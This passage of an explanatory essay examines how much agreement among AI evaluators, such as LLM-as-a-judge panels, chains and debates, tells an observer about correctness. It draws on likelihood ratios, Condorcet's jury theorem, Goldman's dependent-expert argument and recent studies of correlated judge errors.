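# What agreement between AI evaluators shows when they can see one another's verdicts

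## What a verdict tells an observer

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. In a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model (LLM) decides whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. An evaluator, or judge, is any model or person that makes such a decision, and a verdict is the decision without the reasons for it. Because single judges make mistakes, developers often use several, in panels that vote, chains of reviewers or debates. These evaluators frequently agree. Their agreement may be good evidence that the answer is correct, but it may also come from evaluators copying one another or making the same mistake. An observer who sees only the verdicts has to work out which.

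*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical panel. This Microsoft benchmark tests how well AI products read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Human experts break the ideal answer to each question into short claims, and three models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) separately judge whether the product's answer states each claim. The majority verdict is final. In one accounting example, the answer has to state that a company recognises deferred tax assets only to the extent that future taxable profit is probable. Suppose all three judges approve an answer on this point. The first approval is some reason to think that the answer states the rule, but it is harder to say how much the second and third add.

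### The weight of a verdict

The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how much a verdict tells an observer. It is the probability of the verdict if the answer is correct, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. By Bayes' rule, an observer who learns the verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by this ratio. Odds are the probability that the answer is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a 70% probability means odds of 7 to 3. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the verdict carries no information about whether the answer is correct.

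How much a verdict tells an observer depends on the judge's leniency as much as its skill. If a judge approves 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while its rejection cuts those odds to a quarter. Real panels mix lenient and strict judges. On the Microsoft benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the same claims, so there is no reason to expect their approvals to be equally strong evidence.

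Suppose judges are right 70% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike, and an observer starts at even odds that an answer is correct. One approval multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and brings the observer to 70%. If a second judge approves, its verdict is private (given before seeing any other evaluator's), and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, the odds are multiplied by 7/3 again, to 49 to 9, or 84%. A third such approval brings them to 343 to 27, or 93%. The majority-vote theorem, the classical argument for trusting a majority, rests on this kind of accumulation.

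Suppose the only change is that the second judge sees the first verdict, copies it half the time, and examines the answer for itself the other half. The observer cannot tell which happened. If the first judge approved a correct answer, the second approves with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If the first judge approved a wrong answer, the second approves with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The second approval therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3, and raises the observer's estimate of that probability from 70% to 75%. If the second judge copies nine times in ten, the factor falls to 1.04. If it always copies, the factor is exactly 1, so its approval provides no additional evidence.

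Dissent works differently. After a first approval, the half-copying judge rejects a correct answer with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and a wrong one with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The ratio is 3/7, the same as for a private rejection. The copying rate cancels out whenever it is below 100%, because a judge that copies an approval cannot reject, so every dissent comes from the judge's own examination. A single dissent wipes out the first approval and puts the observer back at even odds. Copying makes dissents rarer without making them weaker. (This assumes copying at random. A judge that copies mainly when it is unsure would dissent mostly on cases it found clear, and its dissents would count for more.)

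### Goldman on the concurring expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) worked out the general rule for a human version of the problem, in which a novice who cannot assess the evidence hears experts disagree and wonders whether to side with the larger group. His counterexample to siding with the larger group is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

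The likelihood ratio of two concurring opinions is the first expert's own ratio multiplied by a second factor, which contains everything the second expert contributes. This factor is the probability that the second expert agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the probability that the second agrees when the first is wrong. It is 0.85/0.65 in the copying example and 1/1 for a blind follower, whose agreement therefore adds no evidence. The same is true of Goldman's more general case, the "non-discriminating reflector", who may follow the first expert 80% of the time, or 40%, but does so equally often whether the first expert is right or wrong. To add evidence, the second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

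Goldman names two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach the opinion independently of the first, as a separate eyewitness does. Or the second expert may listen to the first's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after those objections fail. So agreement can still be evidence when one evaluator has seen the other's verdict. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett gives a case that lets us calculate how strong that evidence is. A student copies a classmate's answer but double-checks it, with a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. Suppose a checker reviews a 70% judge's verdict in the same way and never rejects a correct one. The checker's approval then has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, not far below the 7/3 of a fully private approval, and its rejection is conclusive evidence that the first verdict was wrong.

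Some philosophers reject the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. According to Barnett, Jennifer Lackey objects that a person may copy a source only after judging it trustworthy, in which case the copying does give an observer some evidence. Barnett replies convincingly that the evidence is the favourable assessment of the source, so an observer who already knows about the assessment learns nothing more from the copying. Goldman's second factor gives the same result, since a follower who vets sources will, on the whole, agree more often with sources that are right.

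Barnett's test for complete dependence is whether an observer who knows the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty. An opinion can fail this test and still add nothing to the first. Suppose a student rolls a die, copies a classmate's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. Nobody can predict the student's answer with certainty, and it is right more often than not if the classmate is good. But an observer who already knows the classmate's answer learns from the student's only whether the die landed on six. Even the student's disagreement is no evidence about the right answer, unlike that of the half-copying judge, who disagrees only after looking at the case.

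### Common causes and influence

Two judges can fail Goldman's test even if neither has seen the other's verdict. Goldman pointed out that experts in one field often take their views from the same third expert. Multiplying by 7/3 each time is justified if the verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that once it is fixed whether the answer is correct, one evaluator's verdict gives no information about another's. Unconditional independence is the wrong requirement, since competent judges often agree simply because each tends to be right.

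Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, analyse the condition with causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the ideal panel there is a point for the truth, with one arrow to verdict A and one to verdict B, and nothing else. There are two ways to spoil it:

- Common cause: add a point C with its own arrows to both verdicts. Their example is the weather in a jury trial, where sunshine makes every juror a little more inclined to acquit. C can also stand between the truth and the verdicts, as a body of evidence that all the jurors see.
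- Influence: add an arrow from verdict A to verdict B, because the second evaluator sees the first one's verdict.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that if no opinion causes another, opinions are independent once all their common causes are held fixed. Their result does not guarantee independence when one opinion causes another.

AI judges' verdicts can have many common causes. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, list shared training data, alignment procedures and retrieval systems, and warn that multiplying the judges' probabilities together produces overconfidence when their information overlaps. A shared prompt is another common cause, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing judges from different model families does not restore independent errors as long as they share a prompt. The difficulty of the item can also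 be a common cause. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that when judges share such a hidden factor, a rule that assumes conditional independence can stay suboptimal however many judges are added.

A variation on a model by Dietrich and Spiekermann shows the size of the effect. Three quarters of cases are easy, and each judge is right on 90% of them. The rest are hard because the evidence misleads, and each judge is right on 10% of them. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, and neither sees the other's verdict. But both are right in 61% of cases and both are wrong in 21%, so a second approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.24, slightly less than it would if the second judge copied the first verdict half the time. With 76% easy cases and 88% accuracy on them, the pattern of verdicts would almost exactly match that of the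 half-copying pair. An observer therefore cannot tell a common cause from influence by looking at the verdicts of such a pair. An experimenter can, by hiding the first verdict and seeing whether the second changes, because this removes the influence and leaves the common cause in place.

Real private panels show strong dependence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. The Microsoft judges also work from one prompt and one expert-written claim. Pairs of them reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.58 to 0.77, which Shaik and colleagues take as support for treating the majority verdict as "a stable measurement". That is a fair reading, but a stable panel is one that would give much the same grade again, and a panel with a shared blind spot would do that too.

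Dependence does not always weaken the evidence that agreement provides. Barnett considers two people who are each right five times in six. If their errors are independent, their agreement on a yes-or-no question justifies 96% confidence. If their weaknesses lie in different areas, so that they never make the same mistake, their agreement is conclusive. Wright (2024) points out in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that more dependent groups agree more often, other things equal, but that dependence alone does not determine whether the extra agreement is on truths or falsehoods. The agreement rate therefore cannot replace the likelihood ratio.

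### Four arrangements

Designers of evaluation systems combine these arrows in four main ways. In a private panel, such as Microsoft's, every judge sees the case, but none sees another's verdict until the votes are counted, so only common causes can make the verdicts dependent.

In a chain, evaluators act in order and later ones see earlier verdicts, so each verdict can influence those that follow. This can produce an information cascade, a run of verdicts in which each evaluator rationally follows its predecessors whatever its own examination suggests. Chains can also form by accident. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that users of AI judges implicitly assume each judgment is independent of earlier ones, an assumption that is in doubt once a judge's input includes earlier scores. In *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), a study of AI monitoring for illicit cryptocurrency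 transactions, the score that may sway the judge can also feed a fixed rule that overrides the judge. The judge's verdict and the system's decision may then agree even though the verdict had no effect on the decision.

When agents repeatedly see one another's verdicts, each can influence the others in every round. Many systems of this type are called multi-agent debate, and they usually end in a majority vote. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) provides an example in its prompt. Each agent first answers alone. In the standard version, it then receives other agents' messages and answers, with an instruction to reconsider its own choice. The study's alternative version passes on sentences of evidence that the receiver lacks and leaves out the answers, so a designer can share evidence without sharing verdicts.

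In judge-mediated debate, by contrast, two models argue opposite sides, and a separate judge receives their arguments and decides. Goldman discusses the human counterpart, a novice watching two experts dispute. The novice may see for themselves that an argument is sound, which Goldman calls direct justification. Or they may only notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other has no reply, and infer that the first knows more. A skilled debater can exploit this indirect route by seeming better informed than they are.

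### What processing cannot add

The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, applies to every arrow in these graphs. It states that processing a message cannot add information about the truth beyond what the message held. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to communicating models. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a model has in view, and M a message it writes based on C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A judge that reads a long file and outputs "approve" has reduced the file to one bit. A reviewer that receives only that bit cannot gain more information about the file by copying the bit, reversing it or writing an essay about it.

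*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) measured a loss of this kind over 24,000 judgments by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Judges that extracted evidence in one call and decided in the next from that extract alone agreed with human preferences 4 to 6 percentage points less often than judges that did both in a single call. Extracting evidence did little harm as long as the judge could still see the original answers.

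The inequality limits what a second judge can learn from the first judge's verdict, but not what it can learn by examining the case itself. The same holds for groups. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) shows that when agents only rework one another's outputs, their combined outputs cannot gain information about the evidence from one round to the next, though they can when a step returns to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither voting nor debate can yield more than the agents' pooled private information. A single judge normally starts with much less than that, so it can still learn a good deal from the others.

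Tran and Kiela's comparison assumes a reader that makes perfect use of its context, but language models often overlook things in long or cluttered inputs. If a judge would have missed the decisive line on page 40 in its file, a message from another evaluator pointing to that line can improve the verdict. *PACE* (2026) adds that the bound on multi-agent systems holds only for a fixed total number of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces while working on a problem).

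## The case for counting private verdicts

The simplest way to use several judges is to have each give its verdict without seeing the others, then go with the majority. If each judge is right more often than not, and the judges make their mistakes independently, their agreement is strong evidence and adding judges makes the majority more reliable. The user also doesn't need to know which judge is best or why any of them voted as it did.

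### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the theorem behind this argument in 1785. An odd number n of judges face a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability p, which is above ½, and whether one judge is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that exactly h of them are right is C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h judges out of n. The majority is right whenever h is more than half of n, so:

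P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over all h > n/2

According to the theorem, this probability rises as the panel grows and approaches 1.

If nine judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that a majority is right is about 90%, compared with 78% for three such judges and 87% for seven. The figure for nine is the sum of the chances that exactly five (17.2%), six (26.7%), seven (26.7%), eight (15.6%) or nine (4.0%) are right.

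The gain from adding judges comes from close votes. Two newcomers to a seven-judge panel can change its verdict only if the vote stood at 4–3 and both side with the minority. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the newcomers turn a wrong verdict into a right one 7/3 times as often as they do the reverse. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the panel less accurate. Nine judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time.

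### What the margin adds

The 90% figure is an average over narrow and wide majorities. An observer who sees the vote count can judge a particular majority more precisely. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, proves that under Condorcet's assumptions the likelihood ratio of a vote is p/(1 − p) raised to the power m, where m is the number of majority votes minus the number of minority votes. A 507–493 vote, with a margin of 14, is therefore stronger evidence than a 12–0 vote, with a margin of 12.

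For nine private judges who are each right 70% of the time and an observer who starts at even odds, the possible splits work out as follows.

| Split | How often it occurs | Factor on the odds | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 24.5% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 6–3 | 28.8% | 12.7 | 92.7% |
| 7–2 | 27.1% | 69 | 98.6% |
| 8–1 | 15.6% | 377 | 99.7% |
| 9–0 | 4.0% | 2,050 | 99.95% |

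If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a 5–4 majority is exactly as strong evidence as one judge's verdict. A unanimous verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050, which raises a 1% probability to 95%. But such a panel would be unanimous in only about one case in 25. If a panel is unanimous much more often than that, its members are either more than 70% accurate or not independent.

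### Panels of language-model judges

Panels of AI judges became popular partly because they were cheap. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model scored answers separately, and the researchers pooled the scores. On three question-answering datasets, the panel's agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run.

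Verga and colleagues give separate results for GPT-4 and every panel member, although *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes their result as a comparison with the average judge. The difference between the average judge and the best one still matters, because a panel easily beats the average as its members' quirks cancel out. The panel's kappa was 0.02 to 0.03 above the average member's on each dataset. It was 0.014 and 0.004 above the best member's on two datasets and 0.006 below Haiku's on the third. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline on this task. On one dataset, an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73.

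A panel that only ties with its best member can still be the better choice, because finding the best member takes human labels, and the best member may change from task to task. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority of eight judges scored 47.9% and 50.4% in two comparisons with human preferences, almost level with the best single judge's 48.1% and 50.3%. The best judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro in one comparison and GPT-5.4 in the other. But a small model trained on human preferences beat the panel both times, by more than five points in the second, so where human labels exist, training a model on them may work better than adding judges.

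Panels can also do work for which there are too few experts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores of AI diagnoses. Three models scored the diagnoses separately, without knowing which system had produced each one. Their scores generally agreed well with 300 scores from an expert panel, though the models were consistently stricter. The researchers later calibrated the models' scores against the experts' to correct for this, which adding equally strict models would not have done.

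The most detailed recent evidence in favour comes from *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can find and fix flaws in software design proposals. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge three times whether an agent's response meets a given criterion, for a total of nine verdicts. Two human reviewers separately labelled 852 of these decisions without seeing the panel's verdicts.

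| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One human reviewer with the other | 89.6% |
| Single AI judgment with reviewer 1 / reviewer 2 | 91.3% / 88.5% |
| Majority of nine with reviewer 1 / reviewer 2 | 92.4% / 89.7% |
| Majority of nine with both reviewers, on the 763 decisions where they agreed | 95.8% |

One AI judgment matched a human about as well as the humans matched each other, and the panel's majority vote did about a percentage point better. The fairest test is the 763 decisions on which the humans agreed. The published figures imply that a single judgment was right on about 94.5% of these, so voting removed a little under a quarter of the errors. In all 32 remaining errors, the panel refused credit that both humans gave, so its approvals are much stronger evidence than its rejections.

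That benefit is real but small for nine judgments. If nine judges were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. They would also be unanimous in only 39% of cases, assuming they were equally accurate on met and unmet criteria, whereas the *SLR-Eval* judgments were unanimous in 86%. According to the benchmark's appendix, such agreement rates establish neither independence nor accuracy.

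### Lenient judges and unanimous panels

Condorcet's "better than chance" condition has to hold separately for correct and wrong answers. The lenient judge described earlier, who approves 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, fails it on wrong answers. Nine such judges, erring independently, would nearly always approve a wrong answer by majority. Their votes still contain information, but an observer can't simply follow the majority. A unanimous approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 4.7. A 5–4 approval divides those odds by more than 100, because four rejections from judges who rarely reject anything far outweigh five approvals.

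When judges are lenient, then, requiring unanimous approval makes more sense than requiring a simple majority. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on database queries written by AI models. They checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten test databases, and they formed every possible panel from six openly available models. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best unanimous panels of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries, and somewhat under 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones.

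Requiring unanimity therefore made panels less likely to accept wrong queries, though less so than if the judges had been independent. Three independent judges who each accepted 60% of wrong queries would all accept the same wrong query only 22% of the time. Panels that included the weaker models also tended to do worse than other panels of the same size.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) suggests the same conclusion. All four of its AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same 50 items. Requiring unanimity looked better than a majority rule that counted 2–2 ties as approval, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

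### When one model agrees with itself

A cheaper way to get many verdicts is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. Developers often treat the share of samples that give the most common answer as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this practice with 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. For each question, a participant drew 50 answers from a model. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

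Agreement predicted correctness, but weakly. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ordering.

The signal was weakest for the most consistent model, GPT-4.1, which was the study's "frontier" model but dates from April 2025. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of the science questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 48% of those. By these figures, agreement this strong multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1's answer is right by only about 1.2. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the factor is about 1.6, or 1.9 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Ding found a similar pattern in a small check on newer Claude models. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong,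 compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6.

Self-agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

Repeated samples from one model are weak evidence because they share the same training and prompt and differ only by chance. Imagine two models that are both right 70% of the time. The first has a 70% chance of being right each time it answers any question, so a majority of nine samples is right 90% of the time, as in Condorcet's theorem. The second always gives the same answer to a given question, and that answer is right for 70% of questions. Its nine samples are always unanimous but still right only 70% of the time. More samples give a better estimate of which answer a model favours, but they cannot correct a model that favours the wrong one.

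Separate models may make different mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) cites work in which consensus across models was better at selecting reasoning answers than resampling one model. But different models can also share errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the same wrong option on 10 of 15 science questions that both got wrong, about twice as many as chance would predict.

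### The assumption of conditional independence

The case for counting private verdicts depends on conditional independence. Privacy stops judges from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove the causes their verdicts share. In the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why this is hard to fix. Independence becomes plausible if we hold fixed everything the judges share, including any misleading evidence. But when the evidence misleads, Condorcet's other assumption, that each judge is right more often than not, fails, and adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If we hold fixed only whether the answer is correct, that assumption is plausible, but the judges are no longer independent.

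The earlier example shows how much this can lower a panel's accuracy. In it, judges who are each right 70% of the time do well on the easy three quarters of cases and badly on the rest. The majority of a panel of nine such judges is right on almost all the easy cases and wrong on almost all the hard ones, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 90%. A panel of a thousand would do no better.

The effect on unanimity is far larger. When nine judges all approve an answer, the case is almost certainly easy if the answer is correct and hard if it is wrong. Easy cases are three times as common, so unanimous approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 3, instead of the 2,050 expected from independent judges. An observer who started at even odds should be 75% confident, not 99.95%. The real panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* fell between these extremes. On one dataset, its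 unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges.

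## The case that judges share errors before they see one another

Hiding verdicts prevents judges from copying one another, but it doesn't remove common causes of error, such as shared training data and a shared prompt. If these cause all the judges to err on the same items, nine private judges may provide little more information than two independent ones. On this view, a designer should find out how often the judges err on the same items before deciding how many to use.

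### The effective number of votes

Give each judge a score of 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every item it gets right. Suppose that each judge's score has the same variance v across items, and that any two judges' scores have correlation r. The fraction of k judges who are wrong about an item is the average of their k scores. Its variance is

(1/k²) × [kv + k(k − 1)rv] = (v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

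because the sum of the scores contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in 1965 for survey samples whose members resemble one another. If r is 0, k judges count as k independent votes, and if r is 1, they count as one. As k grows with r fixed, the number of independent votes approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.25, a panel of any size counts as at most four.

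The formula matches the spread of the votes, but it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of the majority and the likelihood ratio of a verdict.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Guneet Kohli of Apple applied the formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, a judge decides which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

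On MNLI, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

To measure how much shared errors reduce the panel's accuracy, Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then simulated judges that had the same error rates but voted independently. The table compares their accuracy with the real panel's. It includes RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

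| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Real panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel scored 8 to 22 points below independent voting and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

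The unanimous verdicts mentioned earlier covered 319 MNLI items and were right 90.9% of the time. Two independent judges would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, if each had the panel's average accuracy of about 68% and their mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong labels. By this measure too, agreement among all nine judges was about as reliable as agreement between two independent ones. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented.

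More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI. Weighting judges by their known accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Kohli's headline figure is that established methods close at most 11% of the gap, but it excludes a third method, which gives more weight to judges whose errors are less correlated. That method closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but was 2.5 points less accurate than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. These results suggest that reweighting alone is unlikely to produce a large gain, though they don't prove Kohli's stronger claim that no weighting scheme could do better.

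The ceiling of 2.6 votes assumes that new judges are as correlated with the panel as its current members are with one another. Li and colleagues tested a panel of 32 models on the same three datasets and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli got from nine.

Choosing judges from different companies does not reliably get around the ceiling. In Kohli's panel, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of the two OpenAI models (0.44), and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the count to 1.93. Selecting judges by their measured errors works somewhat better, though it requires items with known answers. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In every case they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and made more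 varied errors, because some of the strongest models were redundant.

### Asking one model many times

Errors are even more correlated when every vote comes from the same model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by sampling one model repeatedly. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can pick the answer that better follows an instruction, the correlation between repeated samples' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.97, an unlimited number of samples would be equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

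Yang and colleagues replaced Condorcet's formula with one that allows for this correlation, called the beta-binomial. Condorcet's theorem gives a juror the same probability p of being right on every item. In the beta-binomial model, each item has its own probability q, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and the jurors vote independently once q is fixed. With error correlation ρ, the two parameters of the distribution are

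α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is close to 0, q is close to p on every item, and Condorcet's result holds again. When ρ is close to 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so on a given item almost all the jurors are right or almost all are wrong. The jury's accuracy is the chance of a correct majority at each value of q, averaged over the distribution of q.

The independence formula was off by a median of 7.8 points in predicting the accuracy of real juries on LLMBar, and by 9.3 on another dataset, PandaLM. The correction reduced the median errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. But Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the votes of the same juries, so this good fit doesn't show that the corrected formula would predict a new jury's accuracy on new items.

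The formula also applies to the nine judges from the earlier example, who are each right 70% of the time. With Kohli's correlation of ρ = 0.391, their majority would be right about 74% of the time instead of 90%. Their unanimous approval would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 8 instead of 2,050, so an observer who started at even odds would become 89% confident that it is correct.

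In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked whether polling models can make answers more truthful when there is no way to check them. Five open models answered yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, 25 times each. The researchers tried majority voting, three rules based on the models' stated confidence or their predictions of the vote, and the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted, so an informed minority can prevail over the majority.

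With 25 times the compute of a single answer, no rule for combining answers consistently improved accuracy. Majority voting raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% on factual questions, left another's at 61%, and lowered a third's from 28% to 25% on expert questions. On questions about future events, every rule did about as well as guessing. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

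The study is too small to rule out modest gains. It used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and 35 from the fourth, so its accuracy figures typically have margins of error of at least eight points either way. Those 35 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer, so models fail together on them partly because of how they were chosen.

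A control experiment gives clearer evidence that models resemble one another. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Shared factual knowledge cannot explain this agreement, because there was no correct answer. Models may respond alike to surface features of a prompt, though the experiment doesn't show how much this contributes to their errors on real questions.

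The conference version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests that agreement could be a warning sign that a question needs checking. This seems wrong as general advice, because Kohli's unanimous verdicts were right far more often than the divided ones. A user who can check only some of the verdicts should therefore normally start with the divided ones.

### The same wrong answers

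In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges that work in different ways make different mistakes. They used two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which write no reasoning and return only a probability for each permitted answer, at a small fraction of the cost of an LLM judge. Rao and Callison-Burch compared these with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, using human judgments of essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

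On all seven item sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The researchers then examined the three LLM judges' verdicts on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 errors in all. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong grade. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%.

Judges who are all too strict would often give the same wrong grade even if they were otherwise independent. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each LLM judge gave that grade to other items with the same criterion and human label. From these counts, they expected 50.3% repetition for Jev and 47.9% for the Decider. Confident errors are probably an extreme sample, since an answer that strongly misleads one judge is likely to mislead others. But across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the baseline by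 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets and by 9 points on the seventh. Juries of these judges never reliably beat the best single judge.

Other studies found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Using better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors.

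### Is it only shared difficulty?

A defender of private panels could reply that the judges' errors correlate only because some items are harder than others.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the two kinds of dependence. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average. The deviations of one model's answers to the same question were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03), but variation in the average errors made up about 91% of the total variance in error.

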